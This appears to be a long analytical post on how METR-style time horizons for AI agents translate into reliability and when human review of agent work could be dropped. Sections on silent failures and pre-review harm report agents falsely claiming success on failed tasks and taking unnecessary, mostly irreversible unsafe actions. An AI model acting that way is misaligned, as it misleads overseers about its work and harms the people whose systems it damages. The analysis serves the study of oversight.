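Ord's model has no setting for steepness, so every agent should have the same ratio of 3.1. All six ratios from METR's data are higher. (METR reads both horizons off a logistic curve, which could bias the comparison. But a logistic curve fitted to results with a constant failure rate would itself give a ratio of about 3.)

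A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, adds the missing setting:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. At a κ of 0.7, for example, an agent ten hours into a task fails at half the rate it did after one hour. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and put κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right about the falling rate. The Weibull ratio is the constant-rate ratio raised to the power 1/κ. Hamilton's range of κ gives ratios of 3.5 to 6.6 at 80 percent, which covers most of METR's measurements.

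| Success rate | Logistic, with R = 5 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, with κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 13 | 7 | 15 |
| 95% | 31 | 14 | 41 |
| 99% | 207 | 69 | 423 |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree at 80 percent but differ by a factor of two at 99 percent, so the measured ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons does not determine the rest of the curve. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, about the level of the best current models, both curves put the 80 percent horizon at about eight hours, while the constant-rate curve puts it at 13. The agent's 99 percent horizon is 12 minutes under the logistic curve, 6 minutes under the Weibull curve and 35 minutes under the constant-rate curve.

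### How failures build up during a run

Experiments that follow agents through individual runs do not support the idea that agents get safer the longer they work, although a falling failure rate seems to imply it.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task made of dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date or following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H, which is Ord's model with steps in place of hours. Across 10,664 runs, this exponential decline fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply beyond some critical length.

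Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from a first mistake, so many late steps were wrong because of earlier ones. Average accuracy would have fallen even if the chance of a first mistake had stayed constant, so the figures don't establish Mittal's interpretation that the failure rate rose.

The results on the hidden chain are better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, always succeeded on chains of two and four links. It succeeded 87 percent of the time on chains of eight links and 13 percent of the time on chains of 16. With a constant failure rate, 87 percent at eight links would have meant 76 percent at 16. (All the published rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs.)

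Mittal also gave agents a shortened history of their work, to test whether the growing volume of text was causing the decline. With less history, success fell faster as the number of steps increased. The models were all small or old by current standards, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to current agents, though the shape of the decline may be a better one.

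METR's curves could be shallow even if the failure rate within each run is constant or rising, because they average over tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant in every run, but half of its tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is three hours, its 80 percent horizon is 40 minutes and its 99 percent horizon is under two minutes. The 50 percent horizon is therefore 4.5 times the 80 percent horizon and 110 times the 99 percent horizon, compared with 3.1 and 69 times for either kind of task alone. The average failure rate falls with task length, even though the rate within each run stays constant, because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy kind.

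*BRIDGE* allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from such differences. In its model, the slope that sets how sharply success falls as a task's difficulty rises past an agent's ability is 3.92 for METR's tasks. Going from 50 to 80 percent success therefore requires a drop in difficulty of logit(0.8) / 3.92, or 0.35 units. Each unit corresponds to a 2.26-fold change in human time, so if all tasks of the same length were equally difficult, the 50 percent horizon would be about 1.3 times the 80 percent horizon. Counting mostly successful tasks as plain successes makes this figure too low, but it still suggests that the 80 percent horizon is short mainly because some short tasks are hard for agents.

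### From ratios to delays

If horizons at all success rates have the same doubling time, a horizon ratio converts directly into a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(horizon ratio)

A ratio of 5 is 2.3 doublings. At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length should have a successor that succeeds four times in five on them about eight months later. The same calculation for the other ratios gives these delays in months:

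| Success rate | Logistic, with R = 5 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, with κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| 95% | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| 99% | 28 | 22 | 31 |

The choice of curve affects these delays less than it affects the ratios, because each delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds one doubling time to the delay, so the twofold difference between the logistic and Weibull curves at 99 percent changes the delay by less than four months.

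An error in the 80 percent ratio matters more, because under the logistic curve the delay at 99 percent is always 3.3 times the delay at 80 percent. The 99 percent delay is 19 months with the *BRIDGE* ratio of 3, 25 months with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio of 4.3, and 40 months with Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3.

The doubling time matters at least as much. With a ratio of 207, the delay ranges from 16 to 38 months across November's 95 percent interval for the doubling time, which is 2.1 to 4.9 months. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the delay would be four and a half years.

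All these figures assume that every horizon grows at the same rate. METR describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends. The near-identical ratios for GPT-5 and Mythos Preview fit that description. Liu and colleagues report a doubling time of about six months at both success rates, though the caption to their 80 percent chart gives seven.

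If that one-month discrepancy persisted, with the 50 percent horizon doubling every six months and the 80 percent horizon every seven, the ratio between them would grow by about 22 percent a year, from 5 to 9 in three years. The delay formula would then have to use the slower horizon's doubling time. Lengthening November's doubling time in the same proportion, from 3.6 to 4.2 months, increases the 99 percent delay from 28 months to 32.

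A newer model can also improve on an older one at one success rate and not at the other. Liu and colleagues estimate that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had a shorter 80 percent horizon than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest that extended reasoning may help more with tasks a model solves only some of the time. If future gains come mostly from methods like that, the 50 percent horizon will grow faster than the 80 percent horizon, and the delays will be longer than the formula implies.

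Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But OpenAI's internal work differs from METR's tasks, so this comparison does not show that the 80 percent horizon is growing more slowly than the 50 percent horizon on the same tasks. For now, it is fair to assume that both horizons grow at the same rate over a year or so, but there are no measurements to test whether the 99 percent horizon does too.

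### Why nobody can measure a 99 percent horizon yet

METR says it does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take. The result would also be far more sensitive to faulty tasks and to choices in the analysis.

The most obvious obstacle is the number of tasks. An evaluator would need about 300 straight successes at a given task length to be reasonably confident that an agent's true success rate was at least 99 percent, because an agent slightly below that rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. An agent at exactly 99 percent would usually fail at least once in 300 runs, so confirming its rate would take more runs. Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't solve the problem, because repeated runs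 of one task tend to end the same way. METR's January suite has only 228 tasks, spread over all lengths.

Telling the logistic and Weibull curves apart would take even more data. At the task length where the logistic curve predicts 99 percent success, the Weibull curve predicts 98.4 percent, so an evaluator would need well over a thousand independent runs to distinguish them reliably.

Faulty tasks limit the success rate that can be measured, however many times agents are run. If one task in fifty has unclear instructions or a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 2 percent of the time, so its measured success rate will stay below 99 percent at every task length. Most of the tasks that METR removed or revised in January had such problems. All three curves assume that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter. If agents have some small failure rate that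 does not depend on task length, a 99 percent horizon may not exist.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also make the 99 percent horizon hard to measure. The logistic curve puts that horizon at 12 minutes for a 40-hour agent, in the middle of the stretch. If success there stays close to 99 percent, an error of a fraction of a percentage point in measured success could move the horizon from 2 minutes to 30. That fifteenfold difference equals 14 months of growth at November's rate.

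The choice of curve affects high success rates more than low ones. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves did better than the METR-style curve at nearly every success rate above 40 percent.

### What an 80 percent success rate hides

Two agents can have the same 80 percent horizon but need very different treatment. Suppose agent A always completes the same 80 of 100 four-hour tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of completing each of the 100.

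Rerunning agent B is useful if an automatic test can recognise a correct result, because the chance that three independent attempts all fail is less than 1 percent. Agent A fails the same 20 tasks however often it tries, but a user who can recognise those tasks in advance can leave its other 80 results unreviewed and have no failures among them. Users can't sort agent B's tasks this way because every task carries the same risk.

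Real agents are a mixture of the two. In METR's GPT-5 example, out of every 100 tasks of around two hours, the agent always completes about 33, always fails about 33, and sometimes completes the other 34. If it completes each of those 34 half the time, it completes 50 tasks on the first attempt. With three attempts per task and a reliable automatic test, it completes about 63. More attempts cannot raise the total above 67.

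Sorting the tasks can raise the success rate more. Suppose a user correctly recognises 90 percent of the tasks that always succeed and mistakenly puts 10 percent of the others in the same group. The user would leave about 36 results unreviewed, and about five of them would be wrong, so the success rate on unreviewed work would be 86 percent, compared with 50 percent without sorting. Under the logistic curve, better models would take about 11 months to produce the same improvement.

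The method requires some sign of which group a task belongs to. Nguyen and Fithian note that tasks in the same family tend to have related outcomes, so a firm that gives an agent the same kind of job every week could learn from its past results once it had reviewed enough of them. Someone who brings the agent a new kind of job each time has no such record and faces the average success rate.

A perfect score in METR's tests is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. METR normally runs each task six times. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 53 percent chance of succeeding all six times, and an agent with a true rate of 80 percent has a 26 percent chance. GPT-5 would probably have failed at least once on some of the tasks it completed in every run if METR had run each of them 50 times.

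Sorting tasks gets much harder when the target success rate is very high. To reach 99 percent success on the unreviewed work in the GPT-5 example, the user could mistakenly include only about one in 166 of the tasks that sometimes or always fail, even if the reliable third never fails.

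## Do benchmark horizons carry over to real work?

Agents complete much shorter tasks in real jobs than on METR's benchmark. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without help, about half of the research tasks that would take a person a little over two hours. The best models then had a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. That suggests a real-work discount of about 18, meaning that benchmark horizons are about 18 times as long as horizons on real work. A constant discount would only push back the dates forecast from METR's trend, but a growing discount would mean that those forecasts assume too fast a growth rate for real work.

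### How jobs differ from benchmark tasks

METR's tasks come with clear written instructions. At work, people often find out what they want by looking at a first attempt, so an agent can follow a request exactly and still produce something that needs changing.

A scoring program checks only what someone has managed to write a test for. A colleague reading the same work would also care whether it is easy to understand, fits the rest of the project and solves the problem that prompted the request.

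The measured length of a task depends on how much context the person being timed has. METR times newcomers, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own repository. A task that takes a contractor ten hours may therefore take a maintainer only one. But a task that an experienced employee finishes quickly is no easier for an agent that lacks the employee's context.

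Benchmark runs also have no lasting consequences. METR can discard the computing environment after each run, so an agent loses little by trying things until something works. On a live system, a failed attempt can delete data or break software that other people rely on. Code that works today can also cause trouble for years if nobody can maintain it.

Some differences make real work easier for agents. Users can answer questions, and they can choose which jobs to hand over.

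### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human judgment of the same code, using 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the original human authors' tests. It passed all the tests 38 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

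METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, and none was good enough to merge into the project as it stood. Four of those 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
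| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of the five. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution usable. For solutions that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, or about a third of the original work.

The model's benchmark horizon predicted its test pass rate well. A 50 percent horizon of one hour, with β equal to 1 in METR's formula, predicts 43 percent success on 1.3-hour tasks, close to the measured 38 percent. The gap between passing the tests and producing usable code came from requirements that the tests did not cover. None of the 15 attempts was usable, so the true rate of usable solutions was probably below 18 percent. On the same curve, that would put the model's horizon for mergeable code at 17 minutes or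 less, at least 3.5 times shorter than its benchmark horizon.

These two projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards for documentation and testing than most software. METR also used a basic scaffold and made little effort to get the best out of the model. An agent working on someone's private script might have done much better.

METR later found the same problem on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software issues. The finding is in the title of its March 2026 note, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

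Most of these faults are easy to miss without reading the code, which matters for a forecast about review. Someone who relied on the tests alone would have accepted four of the 15 solutions, and all four still needed at least 15 minutes of work.

### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

The most detailed evidence on current agents comes from OpenAI, which has published two reports on how its researchers use them. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes success rates between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to examine records of work and judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

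Agents' success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if it rarely succeeded unaided, because an intern can ask for directions several times a day.

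On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, which gives the rate of success without any intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours.

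Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The monitoring tasks may simply have been shorter. If they were not, the gap is as large as the drop METR's curve predicts, with β equal to 1, when tasks get 11 times longer. People could reasonably stop checking one kind of work a year or more before the other.

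The classifier's results cover only tasks whose real outcome OpenAI could find. Its September charts also exclude cases where the classifier was uncertain and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis drew the right conclusion, so the excluded cases probably include much of the work that depends on judgment. If agents do worse on that work, the published rates are too high.

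OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures do not form one series. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also says that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose a fifth of requests are for monitoring and the rest are for serving code. At the rates above, agents would succeed on 36 percent of all requests. If monitoring grew to half of all requests, they would succeed on 52 percent, although the agents had not improved.

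The change could equally have hidden some of the agents' progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, agents improved more than the success rates suggest.

### A rough real-work discount

METR's formula can convert OpenAI's figures into a 50 percent horizon. The calculation assumes that every task in a band has the same length, the band's geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours). It then draws the formula's curve through each month's two success rates and finds the task length at which the success rate would be 50 percent.

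| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50 percent horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks | 5.7 hours (GPT-5.4) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Real-work discount | 7 | 18 |

The October horizon at OpenAI is more reliable than the March one, because the success rate of 46 percent is already close to 50 percent. The March horizon requires extending the curve well below two hours, and it is very sensitive to small errors. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 16 percent instead of 13 percent, the horizon would have been 26 minutes and the discount would have been 13. An error of three points is quite possible, because with 50 sessions in a band, chance alone would typically move a rate of 13 percent by about five points.

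METR's side of the comparison is uncertain too. The interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 3.1 to 12.8 hours, giving a March discount of 4 to 15. The discount would be 14 using the 12-hour horizon that Cotra cites for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest measured at the time, but OpenAI's own model is the better match for work done at OpenAI. The October comparison also uses a newer METR task suite than the March one.

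Even with perfect data, the two horizons would not measure quite the same thing.

OpenAI's measure is stricter about help than METR's. It excludes a task from its unaided successes if the researcher intervened. An intervention may prevent a failure, but it may also be a change of mind or an unnecessary suggestion, which METR's agents never receive. Some of the excluded tasks would have succeeded without the intervention, so the discount looks too large.

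The human time estimates may also be based on people with different levels of familiarity with the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, its two-hour tasks could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, based on the gap between maintainers and contractors on METR's repository. That difference could account for nearly all of the discount. Employers deciding whether to check an agent's work would still need to apply the discount, though, since they usually measure a task's length by how long their own staff would take.

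Other differences make the discount look smaller than it is. Researchers choose what to delegate and presumably avoid jobs they expect agents to fail. The classifier may also count some work as successful when a careful reviewer would reject it, as METR's reviewers rejected code that passed its tests.

The discount of 18 therefore suggests only that real-work horizons are probably between several times and several tens of times shorter than benchmark horizons. This uncertainty is more manageable in months, because a constant discount converts into a delay in the same way as a horizon ratio. At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, a discount of 7 adds 10 months to the forecast and a discount of 18 adds 15.

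At November's doubling time of 3.6 months, a discount of 7 adds 10 months and a discount of 18 adds 15.

### The discount at 80 percent success

Naam makes the comparison at 80 percent success and finds a larger gap. He estimates models' horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, then compares these with real-work horizons from internal OpenAI and Google data. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

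Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, by comparing the companies' internal results with an estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. These ratios include both the difference between benchmarks and real work and the difference between the best model and the models people were using, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are the relevant ones for a real-work discount.

Dividing the frontier horizon by those larger ratios gives a real-work 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar 16 minutes. On METR's tasks, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a horizon ratio of 5 would have an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. Dividing that by the 16-minute estimate gives a discount of about 29 at 80 percent.

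The discount is larger at 80 percent than at 50 percent because agents' success rate falls more gradually with task length at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. In October, it fell only from 46 to 35 percent when task length doubled, which implies that the 50 percent horizon is about 8 times the 80 percent horizon. On METR's tasks, that ratio is typically 5 or 6. Agents at OpenAI sometimes complete quite long tasks unaided, but they also fail or need help on many short ones.

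One explanation is that some requests are impossible for any agent, however short, for example because they depend on a decision nobody has made yet or on access the agent doesn't have. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections critics have raised. Mixing such requests with ordinary ones lowers the success rate on short tasks and flattens the curve.

This explanation gives little reason to stop checking agents' work. If 30 percent of requests will always need a person, agents working alone can never succeed on more than 70 percent, so no 80 percent horizon exists for that mix of work. To stop checking, people would have to identify the requests that need a person beforehand, or agents would have to stop and report them. The problem is smaller for some kinds of work, such as monitoring, where the success rate is 79 percent.

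### Work that needs judgment

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about how well agents decide what to work on. Its September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

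METR included work of this kind in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But two ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

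Training methods are one reason to expect models' judgment to lag behind their programming skill. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works best when a computer can check each result immediately. The value of a new research direction may take months to become clear, and people may disagree about it even then, so a model learns far less from such work than from programming exercises. Users also find it harder to tell when work that depends on judgment has gone wrong, which makes human review hardest to replace for that work.

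### Is the discount constant or growing?

In the table of OpenAI's figures, the discount seems to grow from 7 to 18 in seven months. The 50 percent horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold over that period, doubling about every five months. If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every five, the discount doubles roughly every 13 months.

But the result depends on the success rate used for the comparison:

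| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Real-work horizons grew about as fast as METR's at 35 percent success, which is close to what OpenAI measured, but hardly grew at 80 percent. This matches Naam's claim that growth is slow at 80 percent, and 80 percent is closer to the success rates that unreviewed work would need.

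The 80 percent row is also the least reliable, because it uses success rates on tasks of two to eight hours to estimate performance on tasks of about 15 minutes. Changing the March rate on the longer tasks from 13 to 16 percent, as before, would lower March's 80 percent horizon from 13 minutes to three. The horizon would then have grown fivefold by October, doubling every three months, instead of appearing to stagnate.

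Impossible requests could also make a constant discount look like a growing one. Suppose again that 30 percent of requests always need a person. For the other 70 percent, the 50 percent horizon calculated from the same figures rose from an hour and a half to 5 hours 40 minutes, doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's rate. The 30 percent is invented, but a share of that size would be enough to explain the whole difference in growth at 50 percent success.

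METR's results support a constant discount for at least one kind of difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take people equally long, but that horizons on both kinds double at similar rates. Harder conditions can therefore shorten every model's horizon by a similar factor and barely change the doubling time, which also barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human task times.

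The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which supports the other reading. If companies keep making their largest gains where a computer can check the answer, METR's horizons will exceed horizons on work that needs judgment by even more.

Anthropic's internal data show that real work can change quickly too. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate therefore can't replace a horizon, and it includes work that people checked closely, but it suggests that progress has not been confined to benchmarks.

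For well-specified work whose results someone can check, a roughly constant discount on benchmark horizons is the better working assumption. It fits METR's comparison of cheaper and costlier tasks, and OpenAI's data do not rule it out. The five-month doubling time at OpenAI is just outside METR's interval, which extends to 4.9 months. For work that depends on judgment, there is no measured growth rate to discount, so METR's doubling time is not a sound basis for forecasting when human review will end.

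## What success rate would justify skipping review?

METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success, but it did not propose either rate as the point where people can stop checking. That point depends on what a review costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose a review costs $150 and catches about 70 percent of failures. If a missed failure costs $3,000, review costs more than it saves once the success rate is above about 93 percent. If a missed failure costs $300,000, that threshold rises to about 99.93 percent.

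### The review threshold

Let p be the agent's success rate, c the cost of a review, d the chance that a review catches a failure, and L the extra loss when a failure goes into use uncaught. Without review, the expected loss per task is (1 − p)L. With review, it is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Skipping review therefore pays when

(1 − p) × d × L < c

and the review threshold is

p* = 1 − c/(dL)

In the $3,000 case, with d = 0.7, reviewing a failed result prevents $2,100 of loss on average. A $150 review therefore pays for itself only if at least one result in 14 is a failure. In the $300,000 case, the threshold is one in 1,400.

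Poor review also lowers the threshold. If reviewers catch only 30 percent of failures, the threshold in the $3,000 case falls to 83 percent. At that success rate, unreviewed failures cost an average of $500 per task. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors in records of agents' work. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

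Reviewers can also damage correct work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar threshold, 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate after review, regardless of the agent's own error rate. If r is 1 percent, the threshold in the $300,000 case drops to 98.95 percent. An agent that is right more than 99 percent of the time would make fewer errors without such a reviewer.

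People can also choose how carefully to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error, so a quick look remains worthwhile after a full review no longer is. Applied to the $3,000 case, the model implies that full review stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 93 percent, and quick looks at about 96 percent. Until checking stops altogether, a better agent saves checking time, but the rate of uncaught errors stays the same because people check less as the agent improves.

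The success rate needed to skip review can fall even if agents don't improve. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) takes into account how long other work waits while someone reviews a draft. In their example, as risky drafts become more common and reviewers get busier, the highest error risk at which a draft skips review rises from 11 to 33 percent.

### How the threshold changes with task length

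Longer tasks cost more to review. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work, at a cost of $86, and 404 minutes to do the task themselves, at a cost of $361.

If review always costs about a quarter as much as the work, and the work costs $100 an hour, a six-hour task costs $150 to review. The table starts from that task, with a loss of $3,000 and d = 0.7, and shows the threshold under three assumptions about how the loss grows with task length.

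| Task length | Review cost | Loss stays the same | Loss grows in proportion to length | Loss grows with the square of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $37.50 | 98% | 93% | 71% |
| 6 hours | $150 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 24 hours | $600 | 71% | 93% | 98% |

When a failure mainly means redoing the work, it is reasonable to assume that the loss grows in proportion to task length. The loss is more likely to grow faster than that when other people build on the result, as in a large software project, because a mistake then spoils their work too. For that kind of work, the success rate needed to skip review rises with task length, while the agent's actual success rate falls.

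Review cost also limits which tasks are worth giving to an agent at all. If a person reviews every result and redoes the failures, the agent saves time only when its success rate exceeds the review time divided by the time to do the task, or 27 percent on GDPval. GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, slowed experts down. The model o4-mini, at 29 percent, roughly broke even, and GPT-5, at 39 percent, made them 1.12 times as fast. (GDPval counts a success only if an expert prefers the model's work to a human professional's.)

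On METR's logistic curve with a horizon ratio of 5, an agent would succeed on 27 percent of tasks about three times as long as its 50 percent horizon, and on 93 percent of tasks a twentieth as long as that horizon. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, benchmark tasks between about two and 127 hours would therefore be worth delegating but still need review.

### Silent failures

Some failures can be noticed without a review, because an agent may report that it could not finish or produce something visibly broken. The calculation so far has not allowed for this. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) separates these failures from silent ones, in which the agent says it has finished and the result looks valid but is wrong.

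If people already know about the other failures, the threshold should apply only to results that the agent says are finished. With a share s of failures being silent, the odds that such a result is correct are p / ((1 − p)s). Reaching 93 percent on those results requires these overall success rates:

| Setting | Share of failures ending in a claim of success | Overall success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
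| Telecom customer service | 3% | 28% |
| Retail customer service | 47% | 86% |
| Robot tasks, Codex | 71% | 90% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Code | 82% | 91% |

The customer-service shares come from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), an analysis of 9,876 simulated conversations with models from eight families. The telecom share may be low because the simulated customer could check whether the agent had fixed the problem. Advani could not classify another 18 percent of telecom failures. If all of those were silent too, the required success rate would be 73 percent.

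The robot figures come from *RUIBench* (2026). Many of those failures would have been easy to catch. A fresh AI judge recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's from the final images the agents had already received.

Software agents get more help from their environment. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in their own reasoning 76 percent of the time, yet they solved 72 percent of tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. But agents don't always fix the errors they find. The ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) nearly always checked their work, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49 percent of the time.

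### Harm that happens before the review

Reviewing the finished work cannot undo damage the agent did along the way, such as deleting a database. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. A run can count as a success even if it includes such an action, so the success rate understates the danger.

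The threshold formula is misleading here because it leaves out losses that review comes too late to prevent. If only a tenth of the $300,000 loss is still preventable when the review starts, the threshold falls from 99.93 to 99.29 percent. At that success rate, failures would cost more than $2,000 per task on average, while a person could do the six-hour job for $600. It would be better to limit what the agent can do, approve its dangerous actions one by one, or give the job to a person.

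Reviewing work before it can do harm is sometimes not enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that can act on stored information, verify it first or decline to act. When the stakes are high enough, declining can be better than verifying, because too much risk remains even after the information passes the check. The same is true of reviewing an agent's work. If an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its failures, about 1.6 percent of the results that pass review are still wrong. If each wrong result would lose $300,000, the expected loss is about $4,700 per accepted result, so a reliable person should do the job instead.

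### Retries

If an automatic test can recognise failures, an agent can try again without anyone reviewing each attempt. But *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that allowing more attempts, or accepting lower test scores, can increase the share of tasks automated without guaranteeing that the accepted results are better.

The two agents from the discussion of 80 percent success show why. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of success on each task. Suppose a test checks their results, passing every correct one and a fifth of the incorrect ones. After one attempt, 95 percent of either agent's accepted results are correct, above the 93 percent threshold. Agent B stays at 95 percent with any number of attempts. Agent A falls to 89 percent with three attempts and 82 percent with ten, because each retry on the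 20 tasks it always fails produces another incorrect result that the test might pass.

Each new attempt takes more of a human reviewer's time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that repeated attempts with GPT-5 would raise an expert's speed from 1.12 to 1.39 times that of working alone, but that repeated attempts with GPT-4o would make the expert less than half as fast as working alone.

### Sampled review and proof of reliability

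A firm that can tell which results are risky can review only those. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of model, task and set-up on document work from regulated finance. When tools stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to check, so they had to check everything to keep errors below 1 percent. When the tools cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers had to check 49 percent of the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real work would probably need more checking.

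Random sampling serves a different purpose: estimating the success rate. The number of straight successes needed is about three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, which is why it takes 300 to support a 99 percent success rate. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85 percent takes 352 drafts without errors, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

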